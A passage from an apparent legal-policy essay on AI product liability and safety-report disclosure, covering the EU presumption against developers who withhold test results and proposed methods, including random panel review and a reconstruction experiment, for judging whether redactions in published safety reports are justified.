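This can make disclosure cheaper for the developer even when the test results are bad. Suppose her injury is worth €100,000 and the only dispute is whether the app was defective. She has an 80% chance of proving it with the results and a 20% chance without them. If the developer could withhold them without penalty, its expected payment would fall from €80,000 to €20,000. Under the presumption, a developer that withholds the results has to prove that the app was safe without showing its tests. If it fails nine times out of ten, its expected payment is €90,000, compared with €80,000 if it discloses. The court treats withholding as a sign that the results are bad, which buyers often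 fail to do.

The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count as damage on their own, so an applicant rejected by a biased tool can't use it, nor can a shopper whose order a chatbot shows to a stranger. Claimants also get the evidence only after the injury, and if a confidentiality ring covers it, other patients may not hear about the fault. A court could reduce that problem by publishing the error rate in its judgment while keeping the test questions secret.

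A duty to disclose test results, by itself, gives developers a reason to test less, because a developer that never ran the test has no result to disclose. Liability raises the same problem, as described earlier. A court might still find the app defective without a test result, but disclosure rules need to be combined with testing requirements. Regulators can impose these, as the AI Act does for the most advanced models and for high-risk systems.

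### Reviewed redactions and documented harm

The best evidence on whether these laws work would come from an independent review of redactions. A state could draw 100 redactions at random from published safety reports and have a panel with access to the full text judge whether each one was justified. If the panel rejected 40, the share of unjustified redactions in all reports would probably lie between about 31% and 50%, and the case for Hattingh's procedure would be very strong. If it rejected two, annual audits might be enough. The sample has to be random because reviewing only suspicious redactions would make developers seem worse than they are.

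The panel's reasons would also matter. If the panel mostly rejected redactions because the material was never a trade secret, the state needs a procedure more than a new exception. But only the exception would help if the panel mostly found real secrets that people needed for their safety.

Developers could look for documented harm from disclosure. Large developers in California have published reports under SB 53 since January 2026. If a competitor copied a test method from one of these reports, or an attacker used a weakness described in one, that would be good evidence that the law requires too much. If a confidential safety report leaked from a regulator, developers would have a reason to resist even the EU's model of disclosure.

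An experiment could show whether a particular passage in a developer's test report reveals a secret. Twenty engineers who don't work for a competitor would sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to rebuild the test, half using the full report and half using a version with the passage redacted. If both groups needed about 30 working days, the passage contained no secret worth protecting. If the group with the full report needed only ten, the developer would have shown that the redaction protects something valuable, but the panel would still have to decide whether people's safety depended on disclosing the passage.
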